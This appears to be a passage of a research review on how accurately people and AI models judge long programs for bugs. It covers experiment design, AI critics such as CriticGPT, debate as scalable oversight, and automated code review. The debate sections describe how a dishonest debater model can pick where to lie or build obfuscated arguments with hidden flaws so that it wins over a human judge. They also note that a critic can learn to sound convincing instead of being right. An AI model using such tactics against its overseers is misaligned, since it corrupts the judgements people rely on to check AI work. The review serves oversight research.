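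The table also keeps the number of bugs constant, but longer programs usually have more. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of containing a bug, the share of programs with a bug rises from 1 per cent for one-part programs to 10 per cent for ten parts and 39 per cent for fifty. Among the programs that the annotator labels safe, the share with a bug rises from 0.2 to 2 and then to 10 per cent. A "safe" label is therefore less reliable on a long program, even if the annotator reads each part as well as in a short one.

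### A fixed time budget

The other model drops the assumption that there is time for everything. Imagine that an annotator's attention wanders over a program of L lines, and that in any short interval the chance of noticing a given bug is proportional to the length of the interval and inversely proportional to L. After time t, the chance of having noticed the bug is

detection = 1 − exp(−kt/L)

where k measures how quickly the annotator notices bugs of that kind. Suppose the time allowed is enough to find 80 per cent of bugs in 100 lines. With the same time, detection falls to about 28 per cent at 500 lines and 15 per cent at 1,000. If time grows in proportion to length, t/L stays the same and so does the 80 per cent.

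The prediction assumes that all lines take equal effort, that the bug is as noticeable in a long program as in a short one, and that the annotator searches without a plan. A systematic annotator spends less time rereading lines, and a good one goes straight to the risky code.

The jEdit experiment by Baum and colleagues offers a rough check, since it recorded both time and bugs found. With k set to match the 76 per cent of participants who found the swapped arguments in the 31-line change, the formula predicts that 22 per cent would find the same mistake in the 490-line change, which they read much faster. On average, 35 per cent did. When k is fitted to all the bugs in the small change, the formula predicts that participants would find 31 per cent of the bugs in the 233-line change and 15 per cent in the 490-line one. They found 35 per cent in both.

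The predicted accuracy is therefore close for one of the larger changes and much too low for the other. The 490-line change was mostly moved code, which a reader can skim, so L should probably count only the lines that need thought. The bugs also differed between changes and participants chose their own pace, so the data can't confirm the model even where it fits. In Chromium OS records, Paul and colleagues also found that longer reviews were more likely to catch a vulnerability, but reviewers may spend longer on a change because they have already found something wrong with it.

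The effect of a time limit on false alarms is unclear. If annotators raise them at a steady rate per minute, they raise no more on a long program than on a short one read in the same time. At 1,000 lines, they would then still label 98 per cent of sound programs "safe", but would find only 15 per cent of the bugs. They would therefore label most long programs "safe", whereas under the model of many parts they would label most of them "buggy".

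Language models have shown the second pattern. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), a base model recognised 80.8 per cent of faulty programs of up to 25 lines but only 30.4 per cent of those of 101 to 200 lines, while its accuracy on sound programs stayed fairly stable. This is weak evidence about people, who read differently, but it is another reason to analyse buggy and sound programs separately.

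### Faults between parts, and learning the code

Neither model accounts for bugs that exist only in the combination of two parts, such as the path check that runs before another file decodes the path. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a program with 10 parts has 45 pairs and one with 50 parts has 1,225, about 27 times as many. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take 45 minutes for the smaller program and more than 20 hours for the larger.

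These are upper limits for pairs, because most functions never exchange data. If each part interacts with four others, there are 20 interacting pairs at n = 10 and 100 at n = 50, so the work grows only in proportion to length. Well-organised programs are closer to this pattern. But the annotator has to find out which pairs interact, and some faults involve three or more parts. How fast the difficulty grows depends on the program's structure, which a line count doesn't measure.

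Reading can also get easier as annotators learn the program's naming conventions and what its helper functions do, so k may be higher by the tenth file. Tiredness would lower it. If the two effects cancelled out, an experiment that recorded only the total number of bugs found would detect neither. Placing the same bug early in the program for some annotators and late for others would show which effect is larger.

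### Evidence on fatigue

There is little direct evidence that people get worse at judging code during a session. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) links decision fatigue to reviewers putting off demanding reviews, but explicitly states this link as an assumption. Rahman and colleagues report that many developers in the survey about file order said the default order tires them, but the survey didn't measure accuracy. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study that linked longer review queues to a higher risk of bugs, though busy periods differ from quiet ones in many other ways.

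The experiment by Baum and colleagues comes closest. Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first of the two larger code changes they reviewed and found 3.7 bugs, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. Dividing the average number of bugs by the average time gives about seven bugs an hour for the first review and nearly nine for the second. So participants seem to have put less effort into the second review by stopping sooner, with no sign that they read worse while reading. The number of bugs they found was almost unrelated to how many hours they had already worked that day or how fresh they felt.

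A slower change may take place over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Reviewers also left about a fifth fewer comments on particular lines in their latest reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

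Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people approve by reflex after many uneventful reviews. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. But fewer comments don't prove that reviewers inspected less closely, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. They acknowledge that the agents received updates during the study and that nobody measured the quality of the agents' code. Somebody would have to plant known bugs in both early and late reviews to separate the two explanations.

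### Evidence on rare bugs

Researchers have studied rare targets far more, but in other kinds of search, such as looking for a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in at most one display in ten. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

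*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets had no reliable effect on how well people told targets from other items. However, people demanded much more evidence before answering "present" (a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations), which produces more misses and usually fewer false alarms. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

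If annotators behave the same way, their sensitivity depends on prevalence, and a test set that is half buggy will overstate the share of bugs they catch when one program in fifty is buggy. The same could happen inside a program. One bug in 1,000 lines is rarer per line than one bug in 100, so an annotator may become more reluctant to flag anything after reading more sound code. In that case, the 2 per cent and 80 per cent in the model of many parts would both fall as n grew.

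Whether this happens may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and stretched a category to cover more items as it became rare. Labelling code is partly a search task and partly a sorting task, and annotators seldom learn the right answer, so it isn't obvious which result applies to them.

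Mind wandering may also cause people to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays each, with a target in either 10 or 50 per cent of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. But participants reported this after they had answered, and the researchers could not control when minds wandered, so other differences between attentive and inattentive moments may have contributed.

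A person who makes 1,420 quick decisions about letters may get bored in a way that someone puzzling over a program for ten minutes does not. But code, like these displays, stays in view while a person examines it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes tasks in which a signal appears briefly from screening, where the image stays in view until the examiner moves on. Studies of screening are therefore a better guide to how people label code than studies of people waiting for a brief signal. The effect is worth testing for in code, but its size in other tasks is not a basis for correcting an annotator's error rate.

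Seeding extra bugs into a labelling set might counteract the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 displays with known targets into 250 ordinary ones, of which 10 per cent had a target. People then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained it. By analogy, seeding SQL injections might do little to help people find bugs that allow negative prices. A similar method described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* did raise false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

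### An experiment that isolates length

A good experiment would put the same bug in programs of several lengths, say 100, 300 and 1,000 lines. One way to do this is to cut a real 1,000-line program down to smaller versions that still run. Every version must contain all the code needed to recognise the bug. Otherwise the longer versions would include evidence that the shorter ones lack, which could improve accuracy enough to hide the harm from the extra length.

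*Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) used a related design on language models, moving the same vulnerability to different places in a file while holding other factors constant. Human annotators remember bugs they have seen, so a study of them should also avoid showing anyone the same bug twice, even in a program of a different length.

Each buggy program needs a correct version with the bug fixed and the same number of lines, because length itself could affect judgments. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) found that adding unrelated comments to a function usually made four trained detectors rate it more likely to be vulnerable. People could also come to associate length with bugs, especially since longer programs do contain more of them. With three lengths, and a buggy and a correct version at each length, every program has six versions. Researchers can divide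 annotators into six groups and rotate the versions so that each person sees every program once and sees every length.

The added code should be real code from the same program. Comments, unused functions or code pasted in from elsewhere would give exact control over length, but people can learn to skip such filler and search only the remaining code, which contains the bug. Real code has unknown bugs of its own, so researchers still need to check unexpected bug reports. Larger programs also tend to be more complicated, so researchers should add code that is about as complex as the original. If they can't, their results will combine the effects of length and complexity.

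The set should include bugs that sit in one place and bugs that arise between two places. For the second kind, the test should vary distance separately from program length. Baum and colleagues note that they classified bugs only as scattered or not, which ignores how far apart the pieces are. A long program could have two versions, one with the two halves of the bug next to each other and one with them hundreds of lines apart. Comparing the short program with the long version whose halves are adjacent gives the effect of length, and comparing the two long versions gives the effect of distance.

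Finally, researchers should assign time limits at random. Some annotators get ten minutes for any program, and others get ten minutes per 100 lines, with breaks. If accuracy falls with program length only under the fixed limit, the remedy is more time. If it falls under both limits, something else makes long programs harder, such as memory, fatigue or scattered evidence. The main analysis should compare annotators by the limit they were assigned, not by the time they used, because time used also depends on how careful they are.

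| Design choice | What it identifies | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same bug at every length | Change in detection due to the surrounding code | Long programs may simply have harder bugs |
| Sound twin of equal length | False alarms at each length | Annotators who flag every long program look accurate |
| Real code of similar complexity | The effect of more code that needs reading | Filler is easy to skip; harder code adds a second cause |
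| Halves of a bug near or far apart | Distance, separately from length | A fall could come from either |
| Time fixed or scaled | Whether time per line explains the fall | Nobody knows whether a larger budget would help |
| Bug early or late in the program | The balance of learning and fatigue | The two can cancel out |

Half the programs at each length should be buggy, and annotators should know this, so that they have no reason to guess "buggy" because a program is long. Baum and colleagues planted so many bugs that one participant remarked on rarely seeing code that bad, and the researchers ask whether such density distorts the results of review experiments. Planting only one bug in each buggy program largely avoids this problem. A study of rare bugs would need a separate group of annotators who see, say, one buggy program in ten, so only one in ten of their labels would measure sensitivity.

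### Analysing the results

For the buggy programs, the outcome is whether the annotator located the bug, and for the sound ones it is whether the annotator passed the program. A logistic regression can estimate how length changes the chance of each. If p is the chance that annotator i finds the bug in program j, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × log₂(length) + aᵢ + bⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. aᵢ allows for some annotators being better than others, and bⱼ for some bugs being easier. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds by e^β₁. For example, if accuracy falls from 80 to 65 per cent over a tenfold increase in length, each doubling lowers the odds by about a fifth. The equation also includes terms for the time limit, the kind of bug and its position, and for their interactions with length.

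*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI coding agents whose programs contained silent defects, used a similar analysis. It included the task in a logistic regression and adjusted the margins of error for repeated observations of the same person. The share of defects that participants resolved rose from 27.8 per cent in the first round to 51.4 per cent in the second. An improvement that large could completely hide a length effect if the long programs always came last, so each annotator needs to see programs of different lengths in random order.

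The time-budget model makes a sharper prediction, which one can test by rearranging its formula:

log(−log(1 − p)) = log k + log t − log L

Statisticians call the left side the complementary log-log of p, and standard software can fit a regression with it in place of the log odds. With a fixed time limit that everyone uses in full, the coefficient of log L should be −1. A coefficient near zero would mean length hardly matters, and one between −1 and zero would be consistent with annotators skimming easy code. If time grows with length and the coefficient is still clearly negative, the model omits something important.

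### How many judgements it takes

Suppose the aim is to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80 per cent at one length (p₁) to 65 per cent at another (p₂). With p̄ as their average, the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number of judgements needed at each length is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

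which comes to about 138. This assumes independent judgements. Ten judgements by one person carry less information than ten by different people, because a careful annotator tends to be right repeatedly. If each annotator makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the total about 262 per length, or 27 annotators.

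That calculation assumes each annotator works at a single length. In the rotating design, everyone sees every length, so differences in general skill largely cancel out and fewer judgements may be enough. However, the formula doesn't account for differences between bugs. If length hides some bugs completely and leaves others as visible as before, we could learn a lot about three bugs from 262 judgements of them but little about bugs in general, so it would be much safer to use a few dozen different bugs.

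The number of judgements needed depends even more on the size of the expected fall in accuracy. Detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent takes about 1,094 independent judgements per length. Detecting the fall to 28 per cent that the time-budget model predicts for 500 lines would take only 14, though so few annotators could hardly represent annotators in general. All these figures cover only buggy programs, and a study of false alarms needs a separate sample of safe programs.

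Testing the prediction on 262 buggy and 262 sound programs would take about 87 hours of reading at a fixed limit of ten minutes per program. If the limit instead scaled with length, at ten minutes per 100 lines, the same number of 1,000-line programs would take about 870 hours. To save time, a study could start with the fixed limit and use the scaled one only if accuracy falls.

For a design with this many factors, simulation is a more reliable way to choose the number of participants than a formula. Researchers generate artificial results with an assumed effect, run the planned analysis on them, and count how often it detects the effect. Dewis and colleagues based their simulation on data from a smaller first experiment. Baum and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments per setting and concluded that they needed at least 60 participants to study the order of the code, but they did not allow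 for dropouts. Of the 92 people who submitted the short review, 37 dropped out during the larger reviews.

At that rate, a study that needs 27 annotators per length should recruit about 45. Recruiting more doesn't solve the whole problem, because the people who left had done worse on average in the short review. If weaker annotators quit when they meet a long program, only stronger ones are left to judge it, and accuracy seems to fall less than it does. Researchers can check for this by giving everyone a few short programs at the start. Paying for each completed program, and paying more for long ones, gives people a reason to stay.

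## Helping people judge long programs

When annotators miss bugs in long programs, a project can give them less to read at a time, show them written criticism of the code, have two AI models argue for opposite verdicts, or let a model do most of the reading. Researchers have tried all four, but rarely on long code. Some of the experiments had no human judges, and few used bugs chosen because people or models tend to miss them.

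### Splitting a change into parts

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment with 12 professional developers and 16 students. They reviewed a change of about 100 lines, spread over seven files, to an arcade game with about 3,000 lines of Java. The change did two unrelated jobs. It gave one enemy new behaviour, and it moved a method from the separate enemy classes into their shared base class. Half of the participants received both jobs in one pull request, and the other half a separate pull request for each.

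The researchers had planted three bugs. All participants could open the rest of the program, and none were new to the code because they had first added three small features to the game.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

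Splitting did not help people find more bugs. But with 14 people in each group, the difference of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of at least 21 points, so a real benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

Of these four differences, only the fall in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Six people in one group raised one false alarm each, and only one person did in the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so this is weak evidence.

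There is a plausible reason for such an effect, though. One reviewer of the combined change objected that only one class used a certain method, when the other enemy classes used it too. Screen recordings showed that people who reviewed the split changes opened more of the related files, where they could have seen that such an objection was wrong.

Participants needed only about 15 minutes for the whole change, so the experiment tested whether separating two topics helps. It can't show whether dividing a 3,000-line program helps an annotator who would otherwise run out of time or lose track. The researchers also didn't vary whether a bug was within one part or spanned both.

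### Faults that splitting hides

Splitting is most likely to do harm when a bug spans two parts, as in the decoding example. Swapped arguments are just as hard to see if one person gets the function's definition and another gets the call. A missing check can be even harder to notice. If every part of a program relies on some other part to verify the user's permissions, no annotator has a wrong line to find.

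One remedy is to have each annotator write down what their part of the program guarantees and assumes. In the decoding example, one annotator might write "rejects any path that contains '..' before decoding", and the other "safe only if the decoded path contains no '..'". A third person who reads just these two notes can see that they don't match.

But the notes leave out anything the annotators don't think of. Annotators who don't consider encoded input might write "rejects paths containing '..'" for one part and "assumes that paths contain no '..'" for another, and the notes would appear to fit together. It is therefore safer to let annotators open the surrounding code, as di Biase and colleagues did, and to divide a program where few values pass from one part to the next. Somebody should also confirm each reported bug before the verdicts are combined, since false alarms add up over many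 parts.

### Written critiques

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of short Python answers from ChatGPT. Each critique lists suspected faults and attaches each one to particular lines.

Contractors edited the answers to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. This check selected bugs that were hard for models to find, rather than hard for people. Contractors then rated several critiques of the same code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

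A critic trained like this could learn to sound convincing instead of being right, just as a model can learn to write code that wins approval. The inserted bugs provide some protection, because a rater who has the description of a bug can check whether the critique mentions it.

To compare the critic with people, OpenAI had contractors from the pool that trains ChatGPT write critiques too. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they declined 4 per cent of tasks.

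The comparison used two sets of bugs, and each has a different bias:

- **Inserted bugs** came from the editing step. They were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, but they differ from the mistakes that models make naturally.
- **Detected bugs** were real mistakes by ChatGPT that a rater had already noticed during ordinary work. They are more natural, but a person had caught every one of them before, so the set leaves out bugs that people overlook.

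Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and for those bugs raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. On the detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63 per cent of comparisons.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular libraries or because the bugs were hard. A reviewer who reports one serious fault and stops gets no credit for an inserted bug further down, even if they could have found it in another ten minutes.

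### People and critics together

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques covered more of the serious problems than those contractors wrote alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but weren't more comprehensive. People seem to have contributed mostly by filtering out bad comments, and much less by finding problems the model had missed.

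McAleese and colleagues called the rate of invented bugs "still quite high". For example, when CriticGPT reviewed a human solution to the encryption task from Perry and colleagues' experiment, at least one of its comments described a bug that didn't exist. An annotator who trusts such a comment will reject sound code.

Longer critiques caught more real bugs and also invented more. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking the one with the highest value of

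score from the reward model + w × number of quoted passages

A larger w favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value would produce the best labels, because testing each one would mean collecting labels and training a model again.

In the same experiment, raters agreed most on whether a critique mentioned a particular inserted bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better when they had no description of a bug. They agreed considerably more when the code had an inserted bug and they were given its description. A project that pays people to compare critiques therefore needs some code with inserted bugs, because the comparisons may otherwise largely reflect the raters' taste.

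These results all come from short code. The answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, and 95 per cent had fewer than about 660, which is a few dozen lines. CriticGPT also could not open other files. Any benefit for long programs is therefore extrapolated from short ones.

### When critiques didn't help

Most of these results concern the quality of critiques. In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues measured whether critiques helped people choose the right label. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly.

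The researchers suspect the critic failed because it had only one attempt at each solution, whereas they had sampled the model many times to get a correct solution to such hard problems. This is the closest their work comes to testing people on faults that are hard for both people and the critic. A stronger critic with more computing time might succeed.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied reviews of longer programs, from 75 to 528 lines of Java or Python. They analyzed 72 reviews by 29 people, nearly all professional developers. Reviewers worked without help, or started from either a review by GPT-4 or one that correctly listed every issue planted in the code. The researchers wrote this last type of review themselves but told participants that a model had generated it.

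People without help found a median of 50 per cent of the planted issues. Those who started from GPT-4's review also found 50 per cent. That review already contained 42 per cent of the issues on average, so these reviewers added very little of their own. They reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They also saved no time, because they had to check the model's comments against the code.

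The model's review also affected where people looked. Across all the reviews without help, developers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. If several annotators start from the same critique, their reviews become more alike, and they are more likely to all miss a bug that the model didn't list.

This experiment is too small to rule out an effect of critiques. The estimated odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review, but the margin of error is wide enough that the review could have roughly halved or doubled them. Most of the planted issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, and about a quarter to a third were functional bugs. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models.

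Participants who received the complete list usually kept all of it. That was correct for a perfect review, but it doesn't show that they could have recognised a bad one. Testing this would require reviews that include false bug reports and omit some real bugs. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing annotators the model's review only after they have submitted their own. Annotators would then search the whole program independently and could still add what the model had found.

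Explaining particular vulnerabilities has had a more encouraging result. Vul-RAG is a detector that retrieves knowledge about similar past vulnerabilities and uses it to judge a function. In its user study, people were 60 per cent accurate without this knowledge and 77 per cent accurate with it. The participants were looking at a single function, so they mainly needed help understanding a possible flaw, whereas in a long program they would also need help finding it.

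### How debate shortens a judgement

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the main hypothesis behind debate is that it is often easier to point out a flaw in a false statement than to verify a true one directly. If so, honest debaters have an advantage, and training models to win should encourage honesty.

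A program's execution shows how this can reduce a long question to a short one. Suppose a program adds up a company's invoices in about a million operations, and two models disagree about the final total. Checking every operation by hand is hopeless, but the judge can narrow down the dispute:

1. Ask both models what the program's variables hold halfway through.
2. If the models agree on these values, they must disagree about something in the second half. If they don't agree, the dispute starts in the first half.
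3. Repeat with the half that contains the disagreement.

Each round halves the number of operations in dispute. Because 2^20 is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds narrow the models' disagreement from a million operations to one, such as what 40 + 2 equals, and the judge has to check only that operation.

Debate is more useful for questions that running the program would not answer, such as whether any input can reach a file outside "/safedir". One model might point to the line that checks the path and argue that an attacker can get past it. The other replies that the check rejects "..". The first then points to a line, a thousand lines away, that decodes the path after the check. The judge can now see the fault from those two lines and ignore most of the program.

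### What debate assumes of the judge

The judge's errors no longer accumulate as programs grow longer, because the judge rules on only one step. If the judge gets that step right 95 per cent of the time, the final answer is right 95 per cent of the time for a program of any length, provided that an honest debater led the dispute to the right step.

But a dishonest debater can choose where to lie, so debate depends on the judge's accuracy on the worst step that a liar can bring up, rather than on average accuracy. Suppose a judge correctly assesses 99 kinds of step out of 100 and always gets the last kind wrong, perhaps because it involves an unfamiliar encoding rule. The judge would score 99 per cent on randomly chosen steps, but a debater who always lied about that kind of step would win every time.

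More judges can help only if each is right more than half the time on such a step. If five independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

### Arguments with no visible flaw

Halving a dispute about a program's execution works because the program has definite values at every step. Arguments about security are usually less orderly, so a dishonest debater can build a long one that contains an error nobody can locate. Recchia and colleagues cite this objection, called the problem of obfuscated arguments, from 2020 work by Barnes and others.

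Suppose one model claims that a program's running total never grows too large to store, and supports this with 100 limits on intermediate values. A second model flags the claim as possibly false, but has no input that makes the total too large. One of the limits is incorrect, and neither model can identify it. If the second model challenges one limit at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of picking the incorrect limit. Otherwise the judge sees a limit that holds and concludes that the argument is sound. The judge can't just reject long arguments, because a correct argument for the same claim might also need 100 steps.

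In reply, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side can succeed with a manageable amount of computation even when the dishonest side uses vastly more. Their proof applies to questions that could be settled by a suitable step-by-step computation that uses human judgements, and it isn't clear that "is this program secure?" is always such a question.

Another reply is that the problem may be less common in practice than in theory. On this point, Recchia and colleagues cite Michael and colleagues (2023), who found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after advice from one side. Those experiments used questions about stories, where a debater can support a claim with a quotation, so they provide limited evidence about long technical arguments.

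Code allows a partial defence that most subjects don't. The judge can require every limit in the argument to be written as an assertion in the program, then run the program on millions of inputs. If a limit is wrong, its assertion may fail in one of these runs, which exposes the error even if neither debater found it. However, a limit whose assertion never fails could still be wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also worry that training a model to win debates might reward the answer that is easier to defend. The model may recognise the right answer from many small cues that it can't put into words, while a wrong answer comes with a tidy justification. An experienced reviewer faces the same disadvantage when they sense that something is wrong with a function but can't name an input that breaks it.

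### The NYU pilots, and other tests of debate

The best-known result with human judges comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which non-experts answered questions about short stories they had not read. They answered 88 per cent correctly after a debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and 60 per cent without either.

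Researchers at New York University tried to repeat this with code and described the attempt in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. They wanted to imitate a future in which AI systems understand things that no human expert does, so they chose judges who couldn't program. Each judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which one the function returns. GPT-4 had written the incorrect outputs, which were meant to look plausible. The judges could search the web but seldom did.

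In each of two pilots, five judges took part in two debates and two sessions with a single adviser. The first pilot used a version of GPT-4 and easy functions. The second used Claude 3 Opus and harder functions from APPS, the benchmark in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers then dropped the project in that form. On the easy questions, the models didn't argue competently for wrong answers, and Claude refused to help when its instructions suggested lying. On the hard questions, the models made too many mistakes whichever side they argued.

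Judges did well even with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. If the adviser had always persuaded the judge, accuracy would have been 50 per cent. The high accuracy meant that dishonest advisers weren't persuasive, so judges didn't need debate to protect them from deception. For this reason, the researchers don't regard the result as evidence against debate. With only ten debates per pilot, an accuracy of 80 per cent would have had a margin of error of about 25 points, so the result would have been weak evidence either way.

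More recent tests on code replaced the human judges with weaker models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, rewritten in June 2026) reports that debate beats a single adviser on code, logic and mathematics once the judge is capable enough. In another set of experiments, Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own answers. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without their arguments, did as well as or better than both.

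Elasky and Nakasako found that judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong. This could happen with long programs, where two models could easily overlook the same fault and argue about something else. A fair test of debate as a way to label code would need human judges, programs of several hundred lines or more, and some cases where neither debater knows about the seeded bug.

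### Models that review changes by themselves

Models can also review the code first, so that people only need to check a short list of comments. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how many known bugs models find in review. They gave ten models access to the whole project and asked them to review a pull request, without saying that it contained a bug. A model got credit if one of its five most important comments described the known bug.

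The best of the ten, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had found before merging the change, and 64.2 per cent of those that people found only afterwards. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. If only its top comment counted, the figures would be 48.3 and 36.2 per cent.

These percentages depend on how the researchers selected the bugs. For the set found before merging, they filtered reviewers' comments, partly with a language model, to keep those that described a bug and led to a correction. This set therefore contains only bugs that a human reviewer noticed and the code's author accepted.

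To build the set of bugs found after merging, the researchers started from later pull requests that repaired a reported problem. They traced each repair back through the version history, as Paul and colleagues did for Chromium OS, and kept the clearest cases from each project. These bugs escaped the original review, so they are a better test of whether a model can find what people miss, but the set again excludes bugs that nobody has discovered yet. The tracing also relies on lines that the repair deleted or modified. A repair that only adds code, such as a forgotten permission check, leaves no old line to trace, so the set probably contains few bugs caused by missing code.

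Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 40 tasks and judged 37 of them to be real bugs that a reviewer could have detected. They also report that people and the best model together would catch 82.1 per cent of the bugs, compared with 50 per cent for people alone. Both figures follow from how the benchmark was built. People caught half of the bugs and missed the other half, so they score 50 per cent by definition, and the combined figure is the average of 100 per cent for the first half and 64.2 per cent for the second. Nobody tested people and models working together, and Tufano and colleagues' experiment suggests that people search differently once they have seen a model's review.

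### False alarms, size and misleading comments

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and roughly one in seven to ten of them matched the known bug. The others may describe real bugs, trivial points or mistakes, and a person has to check each one. Every task contained a bug, so the results also don't show how the models behave on sound code. A model that comments this much on sound code too would be of little use for deciding which changes are safe.

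Larger changes were harder for the models too. The median change had 189 changed lines. Yang and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines multiplied the odds of catching the bug by 0.59. For a model that catches 80 per cent of bugs, this would reduce the rate to about 70 per cent. Total project size had no significant effect once they accounted for the size of the change.

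Models were much better at catching bugs that were visible in the change than bugs that required knowledge of other files or a test run. Their performance was up to 25.5 per cent lower on two large private projects than on the public ones. Only 23 per cent of the bugs in the private projects were visible in the change, compared with 46 per cent in the public projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the public projects' later fixes during training, which they couldn't have done for the private ones.

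The models usually looked in the right place, even when they missed the bug. The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6 per cent of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2 per cent and identified the bug in 56.2 per cent. In one task, all the models accepted a faulty condition because of statements in a code comment and the change description that it worked as intended. Repeating the review without such statements would be an easy way to measure how much they influence the verdict.

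### OpenAI's reviews of its own code

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses a model to review every pull request in its internal projects. More than 80 per cent of developers' reactions were positive. The model worked much better with access to the whole project than with only the changed lines.

Positive reactions indicate that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the model missed. The reactions can also be wrong. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge the comments, and they found this hard for code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had at first dismissed comments on her own code that, after an hour's investigation, turned out to be right.

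She proposes that a comment is worth making if the damage it prevents outweighs the cost of checking it and the harm it could do if it is wrong. With p as the probability that the comment is right, B the cost of the bug, C the cost of checking and H the harm from a wrong comment, the condition is

p × B > C + (1 − p) × H

or p > (C + H) / (B + H). Suppose checking costs 50 dollars and a wrong comment does 100 dollars' worth of harm. A comment about a bug that would cost 1,000 dollars is worthwhile if it has at least a 14 per cent chance of being right. For a bug that would cost 60 dollars, the chance would have to be about 94 per cent. A single limit on false alarms for all kinds of bug would therefore be a mistake.

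Trębacz reports that some developers have begun treating the model's approval as proof that code is safe to release. OpenAI tracks how often reported issues remain unfixed, and she says the problem isn't prominent so far. But that measure covers only issues the model reported. OpenAI also uses the same model to write and review code, so the model may miss the same problems in review that it missed when writing. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) present code review as one check among several, alongside monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions.

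### Models in place of annotators

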